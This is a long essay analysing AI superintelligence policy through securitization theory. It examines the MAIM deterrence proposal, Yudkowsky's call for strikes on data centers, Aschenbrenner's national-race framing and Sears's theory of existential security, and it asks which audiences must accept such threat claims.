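The revised edition varies on whether MAIM already exists. According to the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In the summary, states are "already approaching" such a dynamic. In the introduction it "could emerge", and in the FAQ appendix it "may soon exist". When Lawfare interviewed Hendrycks, the host introduced MAIM as a regime in which great powers "might" sabotage each other's advances.

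Something like the lowest rung surely exists, since governments spy on each other's technology, and large data centers are hard to hide or shield. But vulnerability deters a builder only if the builder knows that a rival is ready to exploit it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", and in the caption to their comparison of MAD and MAIM they write that both can describe the current situation "once MAIM is common knowledge". By their own account, then, a deterrence regime did not yet exist.

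The behavior of AI developers also suggests that MAIM is not yet in force. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some of the world's most powerful corporations are funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. These backers would have reason to hesitate if they already expected rival states to wreck the projects. A defender of MAIM could answer that the projects are still too far from superintelligence to provoke anyone. That may be right, but it would make MAIM a forecast of what states will do later, so the evidence supports saying only that MAIM "could emerge."

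### Forecast or advice?

Predicting that states will sabotage dangerous projects is different from advising them to stay able to do so. In the appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks and present MAIM as a description of how states are likely to behave. Yet they also recommend better cyberattacks, advise against underground data centers, and write that "we should not leave to chance" a condition they regard as the default. The Center for AI Safety promotes the paper by saying that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". An observer can consistently predict sabotage, regret it and propose rules to keep it from growing into a war. But if states would not sabotage each other's projects, the case for staying open to sabotage would lose most of its force.

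One reader of the launch post, who otherwise praised the paper, complained that it kept presenting what its authors wanted to happen as inevitable and seemed to try "too hard to make some kind of self-fulfilling prophecy".

Austin's account of speech acts helps explain when a prediction of sabotage becomes a threat. "Anyone who crosses this field will get shot at" is a warning if a passing hiker says it and a threat if the farmer with the gun says it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can only warn, like the hiker, because they command no hackers or missiles. The same prediction would become a threat if the Pentagon or the Chinese defense ministry adopted it.

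Outsiders can still help to bring the regime about, because it depends on what governments believe. Hendrycks and colleagues write that no lengthy treaty negotiations are needed, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". Persuading Washington and Beijing that MAIM exists would therefore do much to create it. This is not dishonest, since MAD also depended on leaders understanding it. But it is hard to reconcile with the word "default", because governments might not be persuaded.

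Persuasion could also backfire. A government convinced that its rivals will sabotage its AI project might hide it, move it underground or hurry to finish it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this danger, warning that mere rumors of fortified data centers could spark fear. If a government reacted this way, the paper's claim would have spread the sense of threat without producing restraint.

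Later events may not show whether MAIM worked. An essay on fear and deterrence at E-International Relations points out that students of deterrence have to use an emotion they cannot observe to explain why something did not happen. If no state builds superintelligence in the next decade, MAIM's supporters could credit fear of sabotage, while sceptics could say the engineering was too hard.

### Two audiences for one threat

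Amir Lupovici, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, connected deterrence to securitization before anyone had proposed MAIM. His *Toward a Securitization Theory of Deterrence* (2019) argues that deterrence is itself a securitizing move, linked to further moves by the state that makes the threat, the state it wants to deter and various third parties. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, quotes his definition, in which leaders "legitimize the adoption of this strategy by constructing a threat as existential".

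On this view, a deterrent threat has at least two audiences. Leaders speak to their own public to justify the strategy and make it credible, and to the opponent to frighten it, according to the E-International Relations essay that summarizes this part of Lupovici's argument.

Lupovici's argument, though not about AI, also applies to MAIM. An American president who wanted to deter a Chinese project would have to persuade Congress and the voters that the project endangered the country's survival. Beijing would also have to understand which of its projects Washington regarded as a threat and believe that Washington would act against them, though it would not have to agree that they were dangerous. This acceptance is weaker than the kind Buzan and his co-authors expect from an audience, but MAIM cannot work without it. If Beijing thinks that the Americans are talking about some other kind of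 project, or only trying to win an election, the threat fails even if every American believes it.

Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage, on the lower rungs of the ladder, because it leaves few traces and causes little diplomatic trouble. However, training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may blame a poor result on bad luck. Undetected sabotage may delay a project, but it cannot deter the developer from trying again. A government that expects covert sabotage may also mistake ordinary bugs for it and retaliate against a rival that has done nothing.

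A threatened state can also make securitizing moves. In *Securitization, Deterrence, and Extended Deterrence by Denial*, Lupovici identifies five linked moves in the war in Ukraine. Russia tried to justify its invasion by presenting Ukraine and the West as a threat, and Ukraine responded with a counter-move aimed at winning foreign military aid. A country whose AI project had been sabotaged could make a similar counter-move, perhaps by offering to share its models with anyone who helped defend its data centers.

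A frightened opponent may not give way. The essay at E-International Relations cites Richard Ned Lebow, a scholar of international crises, who argued that threats can confirm a fearful state's worst suspicions and convince it that it must stand firm or look weak. A target may also conclude that its enemy will attack whatever it does, and so have no reason to comply. Both dangers apply to MAIM, because each government is supposed to believe that falling far behind in AI would threaten its survival, and a state that believes this may risk sabotage rather than fall behind.

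The essay also suggests why the idea might appeal to governments anyway. Some scholars distinguish fear, which has a definite object, from anxiety, which does not. In this account, MAD turned a deep uncertainty about nuclear opponents into a fear that governments felt able to manage. MAIM could do something similar for AI by turning a vague worry about what intelligent machines might do to the world into fear of a rival's data center, which has a specific location.

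### Would rivals act anyway?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and the need for security, would object that this overstates the importance of words. They expect a government that sees a rival about to gain a decisive weapon to try to stop it, whether or not anyone has made a speech. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on this tradition. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

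The objection is strong for the lower half of the escalation ladder. A handful of officials can order espionage or covert sabotage without asking parliament or the public, and they may not care how anyone describes the target. They still have to persuade each other, so one could count them as a very small audience. But securitization theory is built around public claims and their acceptance, so it explains little about a decision that a few officials make in private.

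The historical examples support the realist less than they seem to, because neither led to an attack. The United States never struck the Soviet Union on Russell's advice. It considered attacking China's nuclear program, decided against it and then lived with a nuclear-armed China. The danger was real and the United States had the means to attack, so the decision must have depended on something else, and an obvious candidate is how leaders interpreted the danger.

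Interpretation matters even more with superintelligence, which nobody has yet built or seen used. Two readers of the launch post disagreed about what China would do. One thought that if China's leaders believed superintelligence was possible, they would see an American one as a permanent defeat and would not limit themselves to covert sabotage. The other saw no reason for Beijing to believe the Americans could build it, and argued that a rational government would not go to war over "a possibility of a maybe" when it could give more resources to DeepSeek. Both described a government acting on its interests, but they reached opposite conclusions because they attributed different beliefs to it.

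Realism can therefore explain why a government that feared a rival's project would try to stop it, but not why the government came to fear the project. Securitization theory can help explain that fear. It also matters more toward the top of the escalation ladder, because missile strikes are visible and a government that launches them has to explain itself to its allies, its own legislature and the country it has hit.

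The wording of the proposal seems to have affected how people in Washington received it. One participant in the discussion, who described himself as very much inside Washington's policy world, wrote that officials there would consider it a gaffe to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military force. Another thought that Yudkowsky's airstrikes were, at some level of abstraction, not far from the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and that the important difference was that Yudkowsky had not mentioned escalation ladders or anything else that would show officials he understood how much he was asking. These are only a few readers' opinions, but they fit the first two facilitating conditions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put a similar measure in a form that security officials recognize, and those officials already listened to Schmidt in particular.

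### Red lines, escalation and the nuclear analogy

Deterrence needs red lines, meaning announced limits that a rival must not cross. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that discusses a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime, rivals must be able to monitor these lines, and the deterring state must communicate them clearly and tie them to the conduct it wants to prevent. The state also needs the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The agenda leaves open whether world leaders would go through with aggressive sabotage, and notes that slow-moving governments may not develop the methods in time.

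A precise red line may miss the danger. Suppose Washington promises to sabotage any foreign training run above a certain size. Beijing would know exactly what to avoid, but a Chinese laboratory could stay just below the limit and reach the same capability with better methods, while a harmless run above the limit would become a target. If Washington instead forbids any project "close to superintelligence", the line covers the right projects, but the two governments may disagree about when anyone has crossed it. The securitizing move would then stay unfinished until a crisis.

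Critics also doubt that the middle rungs of the ladder would work. One reader of the launch post argued that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that several vendors already had dozens of large data center campuses between them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence like MAIM's over a race, partly because mutual threats slow both sides down while a race speeds them up. But it warns that better surveillance may make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". A government that had publicly called a rival's project a threat to its survival would then have to choose between launching missiles and backing down.

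MAIM differs from MAD in timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can wait because its submarines would survive the first strike. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival from acquiring an AI capability, and the threat may be worthless once the rival has it. Waiting is therefore dangerous, and the state has to act on a guess about what an unfinished project will do. This is closer to the period before a rival had the bomb, when Russell and American planners were considering preventive strikes.

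Retaliation is also less certain under MAIM than under MAD. One reader of the launch post pointed out that an attacker under MAD knows it cannot hit every silo and submarine, while an attacker under MAIM might hope that its cybersecurity had become good enough, or that it no longer needed all its data centers. Another reader expected that any state that wanted to be first would put its computers deep underground and cut them off from outside networks, whatever the cost.

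MAIM has the advantage of threatening less harm than MAD. Sabotaging a training run need not kill anyone, and one sceptical reader granted that a standoff based on cyberattacks would be far less destructive than a nuclear one. This should make the threat easier to believe, since a leader might well order a cyberattack over an AI project but would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over one. But leaders might also use sabotage often for the same reason, and each use carries some risk of escalation.

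MAIM would also have to be politically acceptable at home. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep their models away from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. The launch post likewise recommends putting protection against terrorists ahead of protection against superpowers. A government that has told its public that AI decides the nation's survival would have to explain why it leaves its own projects open to Chinese hackers. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but by then each had an arsenal that could survive an attack and strike back.

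Critics have also challenged the argument. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, restates it as three claims that lead to two conclusions. Delaney reads the proposal as a forecast that countries "will forcibly prevent" their rivals from racing to superintelligence. The argument can fail at any step, since great powers might not fear for their survival, or they might fear for it but not act.

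In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten to sabotage projects that they "perceived as imminent threats to their survival", and the right stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is more cautious than the claim that MAIM "already describes" the world, because it means that states would be inclined to sabotage on their own but would have to build a deterrence regime.

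Their title also makes a different kind of claim, since the best option only has to be better than the alternatives. MAIM could be much less stable than MAD and still be safer than an unrestrained race. Judging whether it is safer would require knowing how often governments would mistake a harmless project for a threat to their survival, and what they would do next.

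## Is the thing to be protected the nation or humanity?

Yudkowsky would have governments destroy a data center to save humanity, while under MAIM a state would sabotage one to save itself. Wæver wrote in 1995 that talk of global security had no tradition behind it. He later returned to the question with Buzan in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), which gave the name macrosecuritization to securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity.

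### Above the level of the state

The Copenhagen School had concentrated on the "middle level" of world politics, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. Buzan and Wæver say it did so because such groups can easily present each other as threats, while anyone who makes a claim on behalf of individuals or the whole world has trouble finding an audience. A prime minister can warn parliament of an invasion, but someone warning of a threat to humanity has no world parliament to address.

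A macrosecuritization gathers smaller claims under a larger one. Lewis-Jones quotes Buzan and Wæver's main examples: the Cold War, in which East and West each organized their members' fears around the other, and the Global War on Terror. A government fighting local rebels in the 1960s could call them agents of world communism and so present its own emergency as part of Washington's. The larger claim could also restrain smaller ones, because allies had a reason to play down their own quarrels.

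These claims went beyond the state but still had human enemies. A claim on behalf of all humanity leaves no people outside the group it protects. Buzan and Wæver noted that speakers had tried to make humanity the referent object, first over nuclear war and then over the environment, but that this level had "rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", though they thought that might change. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) suggests that states last better as referent objects because they face a clearer opponent, which strengthens a group's sense of identity.

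AI may be an exception because the superintelligence Yudkowsky describes, unlike the ozone hole, would be an opponent with a will of its own. By Buzan and Wæver's reasoning, this should make a claim made on humanity's behalf easier to accept, though they were not writing about AI.

Protecting a nation and protecting humanity also call for different measures. A state that fears a rival defends its sovereignty by arming itself, forming alliances and keeping secrets. These measures help little against a weapon that could kill everyone no matter who uses it, so people who speak for humanity usually ask for mutual restraint. They have to persuade governments to give up some of their own sovereignty, for example by admitting inspectors or renouncing a weapon.

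National and human survival overlap, since no government would outlast the end of civilization. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, points out that a state which ignores humanity's survival fatally undermines its own. Governments can nevertheless gain on their rivals in the short run by adding to a danger that everyone shares, so protecting the nation can conflict with protecting humanity.

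### Sears and existential security

Nathan Alexander Sears, a Canadian political scientist, made one of the first systematic attempts to apply securitization theory to threats to humanity. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) deals with human-made dangers that could cause harm ranging from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He thought the two existing frameworks for security policy handled such dangers badly. Human security focuses on individuals, and national security might even make the dangers worse, since governments pursue it through military power and rivalry.

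Sears proposed a framework he called existential security, in which humankind is the referent object, or the thing to be protected. States and international institutions would provide this security through mutual restraint and resilience, the ability to withstand a disaster, and would plan for generations. He kept the rest of the Copenhagen School's scheme.

He also justified the change by arguing that technology had altered the material conditions of security, according to the abstracts collected in his obituary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*. Once people can destroy humanity, he thought, war and the balance of power no longer protect the states that rely on them. Wæver would not have argued this way, because for him an issue becomes a security problem when someone successfully presents it as one. Sears believed that humanity was in danger whether or not anyone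 said so, and he used securitization theory to explain why governments did not act on the danger.

In another paper, he compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI to see which could destroy humanity, and found that China, Russia and the United States could. He proposed reserving the term "great power" for these three. Anyone making a claim on humanity's behalf therefore most needs to convince the governments most able to endanger it.

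### Why great powers agree or fail to agree

Sears's University of Toronto dissertation, defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023) but often dated 2023, asks why states keep failing to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. He called this macrosecuritization failure. By his definition, it happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive, but states do not respond strongly enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger".

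In Sears's theory, two security narratives, "humanity securitization" and "national securitization", compete whenever such a danger appears. They differ over what is in danger, what threatens it and what to do. No world authority can choose between them, so the great powers do. The great powers have room to reach a consensus if the humanity narrative prevails among them, but if the national narrative prevails, they put their own power first and fear each other more than the common danger.

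Sears named three conditions that influence which narrative wins: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the power and interests of the people inside each country who try to persuade the government, and political leaders' own beliefs about the threats.

Sears studied three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014). In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Gideon Futerman, who writes about existential risk, lists the other cases: the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. For each case, Sears examined attempts to present the issue as a threat to all of humanity and whether the great powers agreed.

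Futerman counts four of the ten cases as at least partial successes: biological weapons, nuclear proliferation, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. The other six failed. One of them, the effort to control atomic energy, began promisingly in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control over dangerous atomic activities. But the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans had one. Futerman treats this as the point at which fear of losing an arms race outweighed fear of the weapon.

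Sears counted AI among the failures too. Governments had mostly treated it as a source of national power, and the great powers had not agreed that it threatened humanity. His evidence ends in 2022, before the TIME article and before most politicians had heard anyone argue that AI might cause human extinction.

The successes are also open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute from a colleague at Cambridge, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among them, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. He also thought Sears had left out a good example of great-power cooperation, the control of missile defenses. That case would complicate the theory, because Washington and Moscow reached their 1972 treaty by reasoning about national security.

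National reasoning played a part even in the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states dismantled their biological weapons programs for national security reasons and only later negotiated the treaty. The United States gave up its program partly to reduce the chance that its adversaries would acquire such weapons.

What governments stood to lose from the measures may explain the record just as well as the narratives do. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the great powers keep theirs, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The same governments would have lost far more by giving up nuclear weapons or fossil fuels. If this explanation is right, the success of a claim about AI depends on how much governments think they would lose by stopping, however well anyone makes the case for humanity.

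### Futerman against Aschenbrenner

Futerman used Sears's theory to attack *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence was close and that the American government would take over its development through a vast program he called "the Project". His position, which he called "AGI realism" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), had three points: national security depends on superintelligence, the United States must lead, and "we must not screw it up".

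Futerman counted 31 mentions of national security in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of humanity. The essay uses "existential" seven times, once clearly about AI's danger to humanity and three times about a race with China. Aschenbrenner wrote that the scenario that worried him most was China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before an "intelligence explosion", when AI would begin rapidly improving itself. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner cast China as the existential threat and the United States as the thing to protect.

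Aschenbrenner also spoke of a duty to the free world and all of humanity. Futerman read this as a universal ideology like those both sides professed in the Cold War. Such an ideology promises to benefit everyone, but its followers usually pursue it by trying to defeat a rival power.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified the essay in much the same way after examining 25 American texts about AI. Most texts from scientific and technical organizations made humanity the referent object, so Aschenbrenner's was an exception. Government bodies mainly wrote about protecting the nation. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. The sample is small, but it suggests that speakers tend to choose the referent object their institution exists to protect.

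The choice between nation and humanity isn't fixed. In 2023 many AI researchers and company leaders signed a Center for AI Safety statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as a claim made on behalf of humanity. Two years later the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which made the state the referent object.

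Futerman mainly charged that Aschenbrenner presented as a forecast something his own essay would help bring about. Once officials believe the nation's survival depends on being first, they will race even if nobody is racing them. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb effort failed, and in the 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

The cost of the technology strengthens this charge. Aschenbrenner expects building superintelligence to take enormous sums, which suggests a huge government effort. Futerman replied that governments would spend that much only if someone convinced them that national survival required it. Otherwise, the technology might arrive much later, and states would give up little by pausing, since they would only be declining a very large and risky investment. On this view, Aschenbrenner's timeline depends partly on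 people accepting his argument.

Aschenbrenner proposed to solve the safety problem by winning the AI race by a wide margin. A country with a lead of one or two years could spend six months of it making its AI safe, while one with a lead of a month or two could not. Futerman doubted that a government would slow down after years of being told that survival depended on speed. To use its lead for safety, it would have to stop treating AI as a national emergency, even though that was how it had gained the lead.

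Futerman also thought Aschenbrenner's plan could cause a war. Aschenbrenner believed that superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Futerman argued that if China understood this as well as Aschenbrenner expected, it would have a strong motive to attack before the Americans finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* later based MAIM on the same inference. Futerman also saw reason for hope in it. He argued that states have less reason to race if they expect rivals to stop them, and that negotiation is easier while nobody has superintelligence than it was in 1946, when the United States already had the atomic bomb.

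It is unclear how much Aschenbrenner's essay mattered. Futerman admitted that he did not know how seriously anyone outside the AI safety community took Aschenbrenner, and noted that an Economist article about situational awareness did not name him. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to launch a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. This does not show that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner.

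### Objections and replies

Futerman wrote in his post that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, then it is "definitionally" dangerous. One of the readers' several objections was that "you can't prove facts about the world by definition." Sears's definition of failure already includes an inadequate response to the danger, so saying that failure is dangerous adds nothing.

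Futerman accepted that he had worded the point badly. He replied that the factual question is whether the national narrative's victory causes macrosecuritization to fail. He also called the definition "quite slippery" and said he could imagine macrosecuritization failing while states still took effective action. The reader thought such a definition would only confuse the discussion.

The problem affects Sears's theory as well as Futerman's wording. Governments might reject the claim that a weapon threatens humanity but scrap it anyway because it is expensive and might fall into their enemies' hands. The danger would then fall even though the claim had failed. Governments might also accept the claim, sign a treaty and cheat, in which case the claim would have succeeded, at least in public, but the danger may have grown. The history of biological weapons contains something of both. A better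 test would record separately which narrative the great powers accepted, what they then did and whether the danger fell. Without those separate records, the cases cannot show that one led to another.

Sears listed the distribution of power among the conditions that favor one narrative over the other, so great powers might adopt the national one because they are already rivals. If so, changing the narrative would do little while the rivalry lasted. Futerman put more weight on persuasion, citing scientists' influence over policy on the ozone hole and nuclear winter. But Sears also gave domestic actors and leaders' beliefs a role, so persuasion could work under his theory, but might not.

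The reader who had objected to the definition also did not understand why Futerman thought a claim for humanity was feasible in the case of AI. Futerman answered that national securitization is often the default but is not inevitable, and that it prevails through a contest of narratives in which expert communities can take part. He added that governments might never fully securitize AGI, and thought this would probably also be safer than national securitization.

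The post makes a more specific argument by comparing AI with climate change. Climate change has a long time horizon and no simple solution, and serious action would affect nearly everyone. A moratorium on AGI would be simpler and would affect far fewer people. AI companies have also publicly acknowledged that their products might threaten humanity, which makes it harder for them to play down the danger as oil companies did. These differences suggest that the claim is easier to make for AI than for climate change. They do not show that Washington and Beijing would accept it, and Futerman wrote that he had not offered a full defense of its feasibility.

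The same reader was moving toward Aschenbrenner's position for practical reasons. Donald Trump looked likely to return to the White House, and the reader thought national security officials might be the only people who could persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously. The reader also asked what the alternative was if neither a claim for humanity nor a pause was likely. Futerman shared some of the pessimism about Trump but still considered Aschenbrenner's approach among the worst available, arguing that it would undermine what people were already achieving through ordinary politics, such as technical standards, safety tests and legal duties on developers.

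Another reader traced the disagreement to Aschenbrenner's confidence that researchers could make superintelligence safe if they had a little time, which led him to sincerely regard China as the greater danger. This is probably the crux. The national claim makes sense if a few months' work can bring superintelligence under control, because what matters then is who controls it, but a national victory protects nobody if nobody knows how to control it. Sears's theory cannot settle which is true, because that is a question about engineering.

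### Who speaks for humanity?

Some security scholars also criticize claims made on behalf of humanity. In *Existential security*, an article that borrows Sears's title to question it, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that his framework is itself a securitizing move because it constructs a single humanity and presents it as needing protection. Past definitions of humanity have left some people out, and governments have justified wars and interventions as the protection of human life. Hobson and Corry warn that a policy of existential security might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

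Sears wrote that the logic of protection stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry doubt that security can move so easily from the state to the planet. They argue that the concept grew out of the practices of sovereign states, so using it for the whole world might bring in the idea of a global state without anyone having argued for one. Sears had raised part of this problem himself in a 2020 message, quoted by Belfield, in which he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and said that his own work was guilty of papering over differences.

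The warning applies to plans for enforcing a ban on AI, such as MIRI's November 2025 draft, which proposes an initial council of two members. A government outside the agreement could fairly object that it never appointed Washington and Beijing to speak for humanity. But a critic who rejects every claim to speak for humanity would also have to reject a treaty that all the great powers and most other states had negotiated openly.

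Governments may also turn a shared warning into separate national policies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, finds that they talk about AI as a threat in similar ways but govern it differently. Chinese policy, for instance, treats such threats as challenges to social stability and national development. Chinese and American officials could therefore sign the same statement about AI's dangers while aiming to protect different things.

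### One strike, two justifications

Sears associated the national narrative with military force and the narrative about humanity with mutual restraint. But the choice of referent object does not determine so neatly which measures follow. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that if one country came close to building a transformative AI system, national securitization might tempt others to preemptively strike its data centers. Yudkowsky's argument for an airstrike started from protecting humanity. Futerman, who favors restraint, thought a lasting agreement might depend on good surveillance and "an implicit threat of force".

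Appeals to national security can also lead to measures that protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government that fears AI-assisted bioweapons and makes its developers remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models. The government acts to protect its own citizens, but people elsewhere become safer too. Stronger protection of American models against Chinese theft would also keep those models from terrorists. They conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on the referent object than on how people describe the threat and which measures they choose.

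A strike on a data center could be justified as protecting humanity or as protecting the state, but the two claims differ over whose data centers are exempt. If the danger is to humanity, an American data center is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and a government must close its own before bombing someone else's, as Yudkowsky asked. If the danger is to the state, the attacker's own project is exempt, and perhaps its allies' projects too. MAIM limits this exemption by giving rivals the same right to threaten, so each project is safe only from its own government.

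The two claims also differ over who decides. A government that defends its own state can act on its own intelligence and answer to its own public. Acting for humanity would require a body that speaks for everyone, and none exists. For nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones suggests a supranational authority, probably built on the UN Security Council, but concedes that its prospects are marginal. MIRI's drafters let the attacking member decide and have a council review the decision. In practice, a national government would give the order under either claim. But a government that says it acts for humanity owes its reasons to people in other countries, including the one it bombs, and they can judge it by its own standard.

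Protecting the nation and protecting humanity differ most in when the emergency ends. For a state, it ends when the rival's project fails, though it may return with the next project, or when the attacker builds superintelligence first and stays in control of it. Under Yudkowsky's claim, building superintelligence first would itself be the catastrophe. The emergency he describes lasts until people know how to build such an AI safely, and nobody may build one before then. Other governments can therefore check a claim made in humanity's name by watching whether the attacker goes on training larger models after the strike. If it does, it has stopped a competitor but left the danger it described in place.

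## Who has the authority to make the claim, and who has to accept it?

A government that bombed a foreign data center would face several audiences, and it would not need all of them to agree. In securitization theory, a threat claim succeeds only if an audience accepts it, but the theory does not settle whose acceptance counts. If the audience is whoever the speaker tries to convince, a minister could securitize anything by speaking to a friendly crowd.

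### Two kinds of support

Scholars have long complained about how securitization theory treats the audience. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote Michael Williams, who called the concept "radically underdeveloped", and report that Wæver himself thought it needed a better definition and probably a division into kinds. Mark Salter divided the audience by setting into the general public, political elites, technical officials and scientists. Each group expects a different kind of argument, so a claim that persuades a rally may fail in a committee room. Balzacq and his co-authors object that Salter does not connect the settings, which makes it hard to follow a claim from one to a decision in another.

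Thierry Balzacq had earlier distinguished two kinds of support that an audience can give. Moral support is agreement with the speaker, which makes a policy easier to defend. Formal support is a mandate, such as a vote of the legislature, without which the policy cannot go ahead. Balzacq and his co-authors call whoever can give the mandate the "enabling audience". If a government called foreign trawlers a threat to the nation's survival, fishing towns could give it moral support, but only parliament could give it the power to seize the boats. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) also ask why some audiences are essential to a securitization and others are not.

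### Britain and Iraq

Paul Roe's *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (2008) applies the distinction to Britain's decision to join the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. It divides securitization into identification, when people come to see an issue as a matter of security, and mobilization, when they agree to extraordinary means of dealing with it. The public can help a government with identification, but Roe found parliament's formal support more crucial because it concerned the extraordinary means.

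Tony Blair, the British prime minister, won parliament's support for invading Iraq although most of the public opposed it. Strong (2017), in *Public opinion, legitimacy and Tony Blair’s war in Iraq*, combined opinion polls with 2,115 newspaper comment pieces and 333 parliamentary speeches from January 2002 to March 2003. Most poll respondents opposed using force for most of that period. Blair thought public support desirable but not necessary. He had a huge majority in the House of Commons, the opposition Conservatives favored the war, and he threatened to resign if his own members of parliament voted against him. The Commons backed the invasion on March 18, 2003. Blair needed that vote only for political reasons, because a British prime minister can send troops to war on the Crown's authority. Even an enabling audience may therefore owe its power more to custom than to law.

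According to LSE's *British political identity and Iraq*, a post on the university's blog, surveys before the invasion consistently found that a majority of Britons thought Iraq threatened their country. Roe ties moral support to whether people see an issue as a matter of security, and by that test Blair seems to have had the public's moral support, even though it rejected his proposed response. Balzacq and his co-authors nevertheless treat the case as one in which the public withheld moral support. The term therefore mixes agreement about a danger with approval of a particular response, and anyone studying proposals to sabotage or bomb AI projects should measure the two separately.

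Approval can also come late. Blair expected people to rally once war looked certain, and support rose from 38% to 54% in the final week before the invasion. His earlier arguments had much less effect. After the government published its dossier on Iraqi weapons in September 2002, only 4% of respondents changed their position, mostly from opposing the war to being undecided. A leader who wanted to strike a data center could likewise act on a narrow mandate and rely on loyalty afterwards. It would then be hard to tell whether the public had accepted the claim or was only supporting its own pilots.

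### Researchers and company heads

AI researchers have authority on technical questions, such as whether people could lose control of an advanced system, but no special authority on whether to risk a war over it. They need politicians to adopt their claim, and the only measure they can take themselves is to refuse to do the work.

Their most successful claim so far is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. According to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed its wording in a speech to the European Parliament that September. The claim thus passed from scientists to the head of an executive, and then to legislators who could write binding law. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had signed the statement, to chair one of the working groups on a code of practice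 for general-purpose AI. In California, the center helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it.

All of this was ordinary politics, partly because the statement set no deadline and named no specific measures. It ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, but von der Leyen could agree with it without promising to do anything unusual.

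Some scholars also dispute the researchers' standing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. The reviewers want regulators to focus on how people build and use AI now instead of on the worst imaginable outcome. Their sample leaves out preprints, books and blog posts, where they acknowledge most of the debate takes place. The review is therefore a poor guide to the best technical evidence, but a sceptical official can still cite it as peer-reviewed grounds for doubting the people who issue the warnings.

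The head of an AI company is in a stranger position when he warns people about his own product. Listeners may find the warning more credible because it seems to go against his interests. They may also suspect that he wants rules that would hold back his competitors.

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow its pace, and he published another essay on November 30. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay pretraining, an early stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on its successors. He asked for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, and others in the industry immediately attacked the idea. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that there should be "evolving limits on how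 smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

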